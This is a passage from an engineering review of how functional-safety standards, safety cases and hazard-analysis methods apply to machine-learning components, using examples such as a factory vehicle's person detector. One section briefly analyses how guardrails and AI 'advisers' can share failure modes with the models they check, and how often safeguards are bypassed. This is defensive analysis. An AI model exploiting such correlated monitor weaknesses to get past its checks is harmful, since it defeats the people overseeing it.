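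The paper also recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate units to assess. Engineers might find parts of the network that seem to have distinct functions, but training on slightly different data can rearrange them.

### Full coverage of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not:

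output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*).

The program that runs the network repeats this calculation thousands or millions of times with different numbers, so processing a single picture runs nearly every statement. It will usually also cover both outcomes of the only decision, because some neurons have a positive sum and others do not. One picture of an empty floor could give the factory vehicle's network code close to 100 percent coverage.

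The coverage figure would stay about the same if the developers replaced all the weights with random numbers, although the vehicle would then be useless at detecting people. In ordinary software, programmers tend to write separate code for separate cases. If they had written a special rule for crouching people, tests with only standing people would leave it unused, and the coverage report would show the gap. A neural network has no separate code for crouching people, because what it has learned about posture is spread across its weights.

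The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), reaches a similar conclusion in milder terms. It accepts coverage measurements for software libraries and for the code that describes a model, but notes that they are less informative than for traditional code and that testers may have difficulty covering the range of possible inputs.

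In their 2017 paper *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a better measure. It is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage does depend on the weights, and 100 percent is harder to reach. But Harel-Canada and colleagues found in their 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that increasing it made test sets find fewer defects, look less natural and produce a more lopsided mix of predictions.

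One likely reason is that a network's answer depends on combinations of neurons. Twenty neurons, each either active or inactive, have more than a million possible combinations, yet two pictures might be enough to activate every neuron at least once. Pictures of standing workers and pallets could therefore give full neuron coverage without testing the combination that a crouching worker produces. Neuron coverage might still reveal that a test set is very narrow, but a high score is poor evidence that the network is safe.

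### The ExamAI argument

ExamAI was a German project on testing and auditing AI. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, two of its researchers, Adler and Klaes (2022), argue that engineers can hardly adopt integrity levels for machine learning. They consider the obvious solution of adding tables of AI methods graded by SIL to IEC 61508. For the levels to keep their meaning, the SIL 3 methods for AI would have to be as effective as those for ordinary software.

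The first difficulty is that nobody has stated how effective the ordinary methods are. The target failure probabilities for each SIL apply only to random hardware faults, so anyone writing a table of methods for AI would have no figure to match.

The second is that learned models make too many errors. A SIL 4 function that acts on demand may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks typically get between one in ten and one in 1,000 classifications wrong, even after developers apply many of the usual methods for reducing errors.

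The first argument is correct, but it also counts against integrity levels for ordinary software. Ordinary software, however, has a long record of service in aircraft, trains and cars. That record can't show how much any single method contributed, but it gives the methods as a whole some support that a new table for AI would lack.

The second argument is strong for continuous functions and for SIL 3 and 4, but much weaker for a model that acts only occasionally at SIL 1 or 2. Error rates between one in ten and one in 1,000 overlap with the on-demand bands for SIL 1 and SIL 2, so taken at face value they exclude only the two higher levels. The rates also include harmless errors and date from 2022. The factory vehicle's network, however, works continuously, and even one miss per 100,000 encounters gave it an hourly rate far outside SIL 1.

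Adler and Klaes also point out that the existing rules suit simple safety functions, such as an emergency stop. A robot that swerves around people has to predict where they will go, and its designers make many assumptions about its surroundings without writing them down. For example, an infrared detector works only if it can pick up workers' body heat through their clothes. A list of methods graded by SIL gives engineers no particular reason to look for that assumption.

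They propose replacing the tables with a safety argument written for each system. Their outline of this argument still includes a numerical claim, that the model meets target failure probabilities. The project discussed the proposal at a workshop with experts from industry, German accident insurers, and bodies for workplace safety and standards.

The discussion brought out several problems. Without objective criteria for accepting such an argument, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same one. Suppliers might have to reveal designs they want to keep secret. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Checklists can also be faster and cheaper. The discussion is good evidence of what would make the alternative hard to introduce, but it can't show whether the alternative would lead to safer machines than graded rules.

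ExamAI recommended creating places where companies can try out the approach, giving financial and other support for writing standards, and bringing the cultures of AI research and safety engineering closer together. The first seems the most useful, since Adler and Klaes acknowledge that safety arguments can be used to organise empirical evidence but not to generate it.

### Where the old rules still apply

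Defenders of the existing rules can reply that most of the software in the factory vehicle is ordinary software. Programmers wrote the camera driver, the code that prepares each picture, the runtime that executes the network, and the braking logic. If the preparation code mistakenly cuts off the bottom of each picture, the network might miss people crouching near the vehicle, however well its developers trained it. Code review, requirements tracing and ordinary tests are good ways to find that mistake.

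The reply also covers many of the rules that Salay's group did not assess for machine learning. The other 41 of the 75 methods in ISO 26262 still apply to the architecture if programmers write it.

An annex to TR 5469 goes through the software part of IEC 61508 technique by technique. It treats most of them as applicable to AI, but often separates the general-purpose libraries from the trained model. The table gives some entries in simplified form.

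| Technique | Libraries and other ordinary code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards, such as limits on pointers | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| Limits on the size of a software module | Apply | Count parameters, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Formal verification | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole AI system |
| Black-box and performance testing | Apply | Apply |
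| Repeating tests after a change | Applies | Applies |

The rules for development tools partly carry over to AI-based systems. TR 5469 distinguishes software for training a model, such as TensorFlow, from software that converts the finished model to run in the product. The first kind is difficult to certify because developers usually take it off the shelf. TR 5469 gives TensorRT as an example of the second kind and describes it as certified. The distinction is sensible because engineers can test a finished network whatever program trained it, but a fault in the converter could change the network after those tests.

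The annex lists requirements tracing as applicable to AI without reservation. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee that is writing an aviation standard for machine learning, describes it as a gap. Engineers can trace ordinary source code to functional requirements, but they can't directly trace the low-level design that a machine produces during training. Both descriptions can be right if engineers trace requirements to the data, the choice of model and the tests, and accept that they can't trace them to the weights.

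The defenders' reply therefore justifies keeping the rules for much of the vehicle's software, but it gives no assurance about the network's own errors, which accounted for nearly all the risk in the missed-person example.

### What the standards bodies have changed

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and it was still the current edition in August 2026. As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. It keeps the existing approach to reducing risk and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing standards, but class II requires additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for class III. A single product can contain more than one class. The libraries beneath a neural network may be class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

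TR 5469 also grades how an AI component is used, from A1, where it can make automated decisions within a safety-related system, to D, where strict separation prevents it from affecting the safety function. If the factory vehicle relied on the network alone to stop for people, the network would be at level A1. If an independent laser scanner provided all the required protection, the network would arguably be at level C, because its misses would only affect how often the scanner had to act. This is a good way to reward designs that depend less on the model. But for class II technology at every level from A1 to C, the report's table specifies only an "appropriate set of requirements", so engineers still have to work out what those are.

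The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will be firmer. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, its first part contains requirements that engineers must use together with the existing functional safety standards. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. BSI describes a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in spring 2026. Its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

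The new edition of IEC 61508, the first since 2010, is further along. The final vote on its general requirements closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did the vote on its software requirements. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* uses the three classes from TR 5469. The new IEC 61508 will apply to class I software on its own, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III, although engineers can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. If the new IEC 61508 appears before TS 22440 is ready, it will refer engineers with a class II network to requirements they can't yet use.

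The software part changes less. The 2025 voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the binding annex for selecting techniques, so the tables that Adler and Klaes criticise will probably remain. The changes IEC (2026) lists include a new annex on development tools and requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. This testing could be especially useful after developers retrain a network.

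In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in cars as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO 26262 still covers faults and ISO 21448 still covers the limits of a function, while ISO/PAS 8800 adds a development process for AI with its own requirements for data, testing and monitoring in service. Adler and Klaes noted in 2022, when it was only a proposal, that its scope included the evidence for an overall safety argument. It therefore keeps the ASILs but relies less on following listed methods and more on justifying the result.

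Aviation is more restrictive. EUROCAE, which develops standards for aviation equipment in Europe, is writing ED-324 with SAE International, and SAE will publish the same text as ARP6983. In a presentation based on a 2025 draft, the two organisations gave a target date of June 2026. By late October the text was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* had moved the target to 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.

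The draft keeps the existing standards for the aircraft, its systems and its conventional software and hardware. It adds a process for the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers do a hazard analysis first, and they cannot use the new standard if the analysis calls for a level above DAL C. The first issue also covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, and leaves reinforcement learning for a second issue.

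The DAL C limit is probably the most cautious answer from any of these bodies. It avoids the question of what evidence would be enough for a learned model whose failure could cause a crash. It also means the draft can't show whether the old levels work for machine learning at the top of the scale, where DO-178C requires the most demanding coverage.

The draft also changes the meaning of "correct". The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also treats machine learning safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are consistent only if a "correct" model can give some wrong answers.

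Proposals from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) could eventually become part of the rules manufacturers must follow. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of draft specifications linked to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or cooperate with people, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation, was also still to come.

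EASA (2026) keeps the aviation safety assessment and the principle that more risk requires more evidence. It accepts that requirements passed down from one level of design to the next may not fully describe how a learned model behaves. Developers would therefore also provide evidence about how data are chosen and labelled, how the model performs on new inputs, and how robust it is. In June 2026 EASA published separate draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which it says extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

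EASA also has levels from 0 to 3, but they describe how people and the AI divide the work, so they can't replace the DALs. A level 1 assistant might only advise a pilot, but it could still contribute to an accident if the pilot trusts wrong advice.

EASA would base the requirements for development tools on how far engineers rely on their output. If engineers independently check everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. If they use its output in safety-related work without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, a language model that drafts test cases for engineers to check might not need qualification, but one that selects, without an engineer's check, which tests to leave out would need it.

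## Safety cases, and models without a fixed use

Adler and Klaes wanted to replace graded tables of methods with a safety argument written for each system. A safety case of this kind must include a claim, the reasons for believing it and the evidence behind those reasons, but the team can choose whatever evidence suits the design. It therefore transfers to AI more easily than a table, which might require a code review even though engineers learn nothing about a network's parameters from one.

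Engineers have relied on the flexibility of safety cases before. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that safety cases seemed the best approach when software first spread quickly into safety-related systems and there were few settled methods.

The same openness makes a weak case easy to write. Teams often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which each claim branches into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence. A diagram can look complete even if its evidence is poor. Teams also save work by reusing arguments from earlier safety cases, but Paterson and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous if an argument doesn't suit the new system. To reduce that danger, they recommend patterns, which set out a general argument and leave blanks for the details of each system.

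### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the York group's process for learned components, has six stages, each with its own pattern. It starts from safety requirements for the whole system, which engineers have to derive by other means, such as SACE. The table shows AMLAS applied to the factory vehicle's person detector, with one illustrative claim for each stage.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
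| 1. Scope | The detector's requirements cover its part in every hazard | Hazard analysis of the vehicle, description of the factory floor |
| 2. Requirements | Marking a person in 95% of pictures within ten metres gives the vehicle time to stop | Stopping-distance calculations, simulation, expert review |
| 3. Data | The pictures include every posture that people adopt on the floor | Counts by posture, lighting and distance; spot checks of the labels |
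| 4. Learning | The chosen network meets the requirements on the developers' own test pictures | Test results, log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | It also meets them on pictures that the developers have never used | Tests by a separate team, with extra pictures of difficult cases |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them on the vehicle's own computer | The same tests repeated there, plans for monitoring in service |

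The first two stages turn a tolerable risk into a number that developers can train a network to reach. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a stop-sign detector. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver. They divide that by the number of signs on those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision rules then determine how many pictures of each sign the detector must get right. In the example, it must detect the sign in 95 percent of pictures taken within 80 metres of it. The step from signs to pictures has the same weakness as Pai's calculation for aircraft signs, because misses in successive pictures are not independent.

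A second requirement limits false stop signs to less than 1 percent of pictures. At ten pictures a second, a detector close to that limit would report a false sign about every ten seconds, so other software has to discard signs that appear only briefly.

The example then combines these requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the detector must reach in rain, fog and glare. The score reflects misses, false alarms and position errors. Paterson and colleagues say that a single value can rarely define safe performance. Fewer false alarms could offset extra misses in the score, so the team still has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees each of the original requirements.

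In the data stage, engineers check that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. It also adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. The verification team collects more difficult pictures, such as a partly hidden sign in fog. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, but available methods don't yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses.

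### A complete case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for the person detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera picture for a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects pictures unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

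The operational design domain is simple: a rural lane in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 of the documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS prescribes. The case covers only people who are upright. Writing the context down lets a reader see that the case offers no assurance about anyone sitting or lying in the road. The factory vehicle's manufacturer could not use the same exclusion, because workers crouch beside pallets.

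Borg and colleagues required the network to identify people within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy. They took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it was adequate. Because they did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents, their safety case gives stronger evidence that the network met its target than that the target was right.

Independent testers used 208,884 pictures of people and objects that had not appeared in training. The person detector alone raised too many false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem, but it also rejected pictures of real people, so the share of people missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent, still below the 7 percent limit.

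The detailed results are more worrying. The only man in these test pictures was a construction worker. The system missed him in 54 of about 67,600 pictures without the anomaly detector and in 2,600 with it, probably because the training pictures showed only three people, all in casual or office clothes. A factory that added a similar safeguard could make its vehicle worse at detecting people in work clothes. The complete system also missed 22 percent of partly visible people, but there were too few of these pictures to affect the average much.

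For the deployment stage, Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path. The system detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, and the car avoided a collision in 23 of them. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away and the car could not stop in time. The detector met its requirements in both, so a sound safety case for the component doesn't guarantee a safe outcome for the vehicle.

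Borg and colleagues also found that simulated data are especially limited as a source of objects other than people. Their simulated objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, whereas real roads have mannequins, statues and posters.

### What other teams learned

In medicine, the hardest part was often deciding what "safe" meant. One team applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge because treatment is complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could lead to them.

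Safety work continues after deployment because use can reveal new hazards. Users of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer encountered hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one case, the model correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue. An accuracy test that counts only diagnoses would score this as a success. The team had to return to the hazard analysis from the first stage.

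Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to set precise safety targets and how to justify the criteria for data. These questions are about how much evidence is enough, which a fixed form of argument can't determine. Paterson and colleagues also say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not for generative models such as large language models.

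### Upstream and downstream safety

That restriction matters because every later stage of AMLAS depends on the first, which fixes the use and the environment. A general-purpose model has no fixed use or environment when its developer releases it. One customer may use it to plan a ship's voyage and another to write advertisements.

McDermid and colleagues distinguish between downstream and upstream safety work. Downstream work is the traditional kind, in which engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. Upstream work is what model developers do before anyone has chosen an application. They test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, and ask experts to try to make the model misbehave.

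Upstream and downstream results are hard to compare. In upstream tests, tens of percent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards may succeed, whereas downstream targets can be failure rates of one in a million hours or lower. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can judge how bad the upstream figure is without knowing how the model will be used. A shipping company also needs to know whether the model will plot a course across a sandbank, which a test about weapons doesn't measure.

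McDermid and colleagues suggest turning general weaknesses into specific questions. One such weakness is "distributional shift", where a model receives inputs unlike its training data. For a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the signs differ, whether similar signs mean the same thing, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can read them. This is close to a HAZOP with new guide words. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative and expect the work to need automation because models are so large and change so fast.

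Common mode failure analysis may be easier to transfer. Common mode failures occur when several parts fail in the same way at the same time. McDermid and colleagues suggest looking for them in guardrails, the filters and other controls meant to stop a model from doing harm. Suppose that a model complies with one harmful request in 20, and that a guardrail lets through one in 20. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in 400 gets past both. If the guardrail is a fine-tuned copy of the same model, it might let through half of the harmful requests that the model complies with, and one in 40 would get past both. As with two detectors, testers would have to count how many of the requests that get past the model also get past the guardrail.

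The same analysis counts against "deference", a proposed safety argument that relies on a trusted AI adviser's judgement that another model is safe. McDermid and colleagues think this is probably the argument most prone to common mode failure, unless the adviser is a different model trained on different data. Even those differences may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

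Upstream work resembles an existing practice in the car industry. ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for a flat electric motor. If a motor on the rear axle cuts out, a car that also has a motor for each front wheel still has some drive, but a car with only the rear motor has none. The supplier has to consider every possible layout, which is more work than analysing one design. A language model is harder still to analyse this way, because nobody can list all its uses, whereas a motor has perhaps a handful of layouts.

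McDermid and colleagues would therefore divide the safety case into modules. The model's developer would supply the argument about its capabilities and guardrails. Whoever builds an application would argue that the model suits that purpose and that the whole system is safe. A further module would cover ethics. This division is sensible, but the modules fit together only if the developer's assumptions hold in the application, and the developer had to make those assumptions without seeing the application.

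### Giving the model a stated use

Khlaaf's operational design domain would supply the missing context for one intended use at a time. Her eight kinds of people and seven kinds of assets give assessors 56 pairs to consider for a single application. Across all 17 of her application areas, that becomes 952 combinations, without counting the other two of her five categories. These numbers support her objection to assessing a model for every possible use at once.

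However, writing down an operational design domain doesn't keep a model inside it. A factory can put up a fence and use a light sensor to detect when the floor is too dark for the vehicle. It is much harder to detect that someone is using a general office assistant to decide a patient's dose.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes some claims that software can enforce. For example, a company might claim that a system is safe when it processes text from internal sources and only authorised staff use it, or that it cannot connect to outside networks. Conventional engineers can check such access controls without understanding the model, so this is probably where established practice helps most with general-purpose models.

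The claims in a safety case depend on the system being configured as the case assumes. Suppose a company tests how well a model can break into computers, and tells the model that everything in the test is simulated. The argument that the test is safe assumes an isolated network. If someone mistakenly connects that network to the internet, the same commands may break into a real company's systems. The safety case then no longer holds, even though the model and its instructions have not changed. It should have included the results of an attempt to reach the internet from inside the test, and evidence that a separate device blocked outgoing traffic.

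Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases claim a system is no worse than some baseline without saying how well the baseline itself was assured. At most 10 percent of the studies link their claims to monitoring in service.

Their own example gives a general-purpose model one narrow use. A government team used two human reviewers to score bids for contracts, then replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. No correct scores exist, so the team claimed only that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the human and the model were inconsistent 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two humans. The team had set a limit of 5 percent.

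The example shows that a safety case for a general-purpose model becomes manageable once someone fixes the task. But it is weak evidence about this system, because a difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. The figures also measure only consistency, so they would not reveal a bias against small suppliers if the reviewers shared it.

### When the model changes

A safety case describes one version of a model. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) explains that retraining can invalidate the case, because engineers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the new model. Under current practice, the team would have to repeat the whole AMLAS process.

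Transfer assurance is a proposal to redo only part of the assurance work. It takes its name from transfer learning, in which developers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers. The process has three stages.

In one approach, engineers build the model and its safety case, then search the case for assumptions that could stop being true and design a monitor for each. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained on adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. Another example is a classifier that meets a certain kind of object once every ten hours and classifies it correctly 87 percent of the time, so it makes an error on such an object about once every 77 hours. If the objects start to appear every hour, the errors occur about every eight hours, and a monitor that counts the objects would detect the change.

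The second stage begins when a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model. People then judge how the change affects the safety case, and they may not need to retrain the model. If the factory moved its labels to the bottom of the pallets and people began to crouch more often, the manufacturer could keep the vehicle out of those aisles and narrow the safety case to match.

If the team does retrain, it repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS in the third stage. Picardi and colleagues suggest that it may not need new assurance for old data or for the layers it kept fixed. This is reasonable for the data, since the labels on old pictures are as accurate as they were before. It is much less convincing for the fixed layers, because every picture also passes through the retrained layers, so an old test result for standing workers may no longer hold. Rerunning the stored tests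 takes little effort, and a team should probably do it after every change, even if it keeps most of the written argument.

Picardi and colleagues conceded in 2023 that they did not yet have a strategy for partially assuring such models, or guidance on when to collect new data and when to restrict a model's use. Transfer assurance was therefore more a research plan than a method manufacturers could follow.

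Companies that build on someone else's model have less control, because the supplier may change it without telling them. For updates in general, Lee and colleagues propose a pattern in which the team shows that it followed a controlled process, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, and that measurements in service stay within limits set in advance. The comparison needs a fixed reference, such as the version in the original safety case. If each version is compared only with the previous one and may add half a percentage point to the rate of missed people, ten updates could add five points without any of them failing the test.

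## What evidence would let practitioners rely on reuse

A safety case depends on the techniques that produce its evidence. If a manufacturer supports a claim about its factory vehicle with an FMEA, the regulator needs a reason to believe that an FMEA finds most of the ways a learned component can cause harm. Researchers have published very little evidence that it does.

### What researchers have tested

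Silva Neto and colleagues made the widest search. On 26 August 2022 they searched five databases for papers that combined terms for AI with terms such as "hazard analysis", and found 5,090. They judged 978 of these relevant to AI and safety in some way, based on titles, abstracts and keywords. They read in full the 329 that seemed to be about assuring the safety of AI-based systems.

Silva Neto and colleagues found no extensive analysis of whether engineers can reuse established techniques. None of the 329 papers they reviewed proposed the question for future research, so they added it to their own list of research topics. They also added the cost of assuring an AI-based system in a real project, which nobody had assessed.

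The gap may be a little smaller than it looks. The reviewers excluded preprints, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. Their search phrases included "hazard analysis" and "safety case" but not FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, so they would have missed a trial whose title, abstract and keywords mentioned only FMEA.

The review graded 144 of the 329 papers as high quality, 70 as average and 115 as low. The grades measure how much each paper contributed to the review's aims, so they are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. A well-argued proposal could get a high grade even if nobody had tried it.

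Many of the papers were proposals of that kind. Silva Neto and colleagues name nine whose main result is the method itself, with no case study. In one of them, Tarrisse and colleagues examined how far IEC 61508 suits AI and outlined a five-step process, but did not give the techniques for each step or apply the process. Researchers who tested their own methods reported mostly favourable results, and the reviewers infer from these that most of the methods could improve safety. That inference is generous, because the inventors of a method usually also choose the system it is tested on and decide what counts as success.

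In one of the more informative trials, Salay and colleagues applied FMECA, a form of FMEA that also ranks failures by how critical they are, to a learned driving system that keeps to its lane or changes lanes to avoid obstacles. They found failure modes specific to AI, including deliberate attacks on the input. But the number of system states to consider grew so quickly that they called for ways to simplify the analysis. A technique can therefore work in principle but require more effort than a project has available.

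Reviews published since then have not filled the gap. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel and Jung, 2025) traces some of the difficulties of automated driving to a lack of standardized conditions for specifying what the system should do. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Shahbeigi, 2025) cautions that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning. Both give good reasons to doubt that teams will have the clear statement of intended behaviour that HAZOP needs, but only a trial could show how many hazards they would miss as a result. Monitoring in service might have provided such evidence, but the 2026 review of safety cases by Lee and colleagues found that few studies linked their claims to it.

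In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were studying the risks. They reviewed papers published from 2015 to 2020 in 16 journals and conference series, and found 140 that were relevant.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
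| The safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 |
| Using machine learning as a tool to analyse safety | 74 |

The first two figures are almost equal, which surprised Askarpour and colleagues. They wondered whether they had missed papers on driving systems that never use the word "safety", so they added two transport conferences. In six years, one had published nothing on the safety of systems that contain machine learning, and the other had published only a couple of papers. The researchers concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before 2020 and probably still held for cars.

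These counts are rough. The 140 papers include two on "safe screening rules", a statistical shortcut for discarding variables, which is unrelated to accidents. The counts also don't measure whether the methods work. But they suggest that the venues where car researchers publish contained little safety research on cars, where a failed technique could do great harm.

### A research agenda without this question

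The National Academies' report on machine learning falls between supporters and critics of reuse. Its chapter on current practice, *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), describes hazard analysis, FMEA and redundancy as basic tools and proposes changes to the V-shaped process around them. The next chapter, *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025), goes further and calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

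The agenda lists ten research gaps, including the need for tools to specify training data, public data sets for safety-critical tasks, ways to detect when a model relies on a misleading correlation, and better measures of uncertainty. None is about whether FMEA, HAZOP or STPA still finds the hazards when a system contains a learned model. The closest is a gap in methods for evaluating whole systems in the setting where people use them, an area the National Academies describe as largely unexplored.

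This omission is odd, because engineers will keep using the old techniques while they wait for the new discipline. The agenda could still help fill the gap, because the National Academies want each public data set to divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Researchers could give teams the description of such a task, withhold the list of scenarios, and see how many of the dangerous ones the teams identify.

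### Whether engineers use the techniques

A technique that works in a trial improves safety only if companies use it. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people for half an hour each. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI.

Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal hazard analysis process that their company used and tracked, and even that company had trouble keeping the analysis up to date as the product changed. People recorded hazards in spreadsheets. One company knew of specialist software but would not pay for it. Another interviewee had invented a method and tried it at a company, which liked its reasoning but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A consultant's client had struggled to train staff in STPA.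 The teacher covered fault tree analysis in class but saw no sign that students used it afterwards.

Some obstacles were unrelated to the techniques. Interviewees said that companies outside regulated industries had little incentive to look for hazards, and that some avoided looking because a written record could make them liable. One team left its designer out of hazard discussions because his job title did not include "AI".

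Interviews with eight people, recruited through personal connections, can't show how common any of this is. Martelaro and colleagues had approached 37 people, and two of those who agreed asked to see the questions first. People interested in safety were also probably more willing to talk, so ordinary practice may be worse. The interviews weaken the argument for reuse that practitioners already know the old methods. Railway and aircraft engineers do, but many people who build AI products would have to learn HAZOP or FMEA from scratch.

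### How well the old techniques were tested

It would be unfair to demand proof that a technique works on AI if no one has shown that it works on ordinary machines. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) looked for such proof for quantitative risk assessment, which calculates how likely a system is to cause harm, often using fault trees. McDermid, an engineer at York, later co-wrote the 2019 paper in favour of reuse.

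They divided the case for the practice into three claims. The strongest is that the final number is accurate enough to support decisions, such as whether a plant meets its safety target. A weaker claim is that calculating the number improves safety more than similar work without numbers would for the same money. The weakest is that the practice does some good.

Rae and colleagues consider the first claim false. Their main evidence comes from exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants using the same source data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill civilians often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by a factor of a million. A millionfold difference could mean that one team expected such deaths once in 100 years and another once in 100 million years. The teams could choose their own methods, so the exercises don't show how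 much their estimates would have differed if they had all used a single prescribed technique.

Decisions often need far more accuracy than that. Suppose an aircraft system may have at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous faults per flight hour, and analysts estimate 8 × 10⁻⁷. If the true rate is more than 25 percent above the estimate, the system misses its target.

People rarely learn from experience that they have underestimated an accident rate. If analysts predict one accident in a million years and the true rate is one in 1,000 years, a plant still has a 96 percent chance of running for 40 years without an accident. If it did, its owners would probably conclude that the analysis had been right.

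Rae and colleagues found the second claim untested and the third plausible but not much help, since a laborious technique can take time away from better ones. The critics' evidence was sometimes poor too. One critic wrote that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, but based this on someone else's hypothetical remark.

Some direct evidence exists on how well methods for finding hazards work. Suokas and Pyy compared hazard analyses of chemical plants with the accidents and incidents of the following years, and found significant gaps in the analyses. The analyses covered physical failures best and management and design problems worst. Carter and Smith compared analyses of construction projects with a large database of known hazards and found similar gaps. These results should worry anyone who plans to reuse the methods on learned models, because a gap in the training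 data is much more like a design problem than a physical failure.

Rae and colleagues propose a five-level scale for judging a risk assessment. To reach a level, an assessment must be free of all the flaws listed for the levels below it. The scale lists 78 flaws in total.

| Level | Meaning | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | Nobody can reconstruct how the analysts got their result | The report does not describe the methods |
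| 2. Invalid | The flaws cause much more uncertainty than the risk itself | The analysts ignore the software |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The flaws cause about as much uncertainty as the risk itself | The analysts wrongly treat failures as independent |
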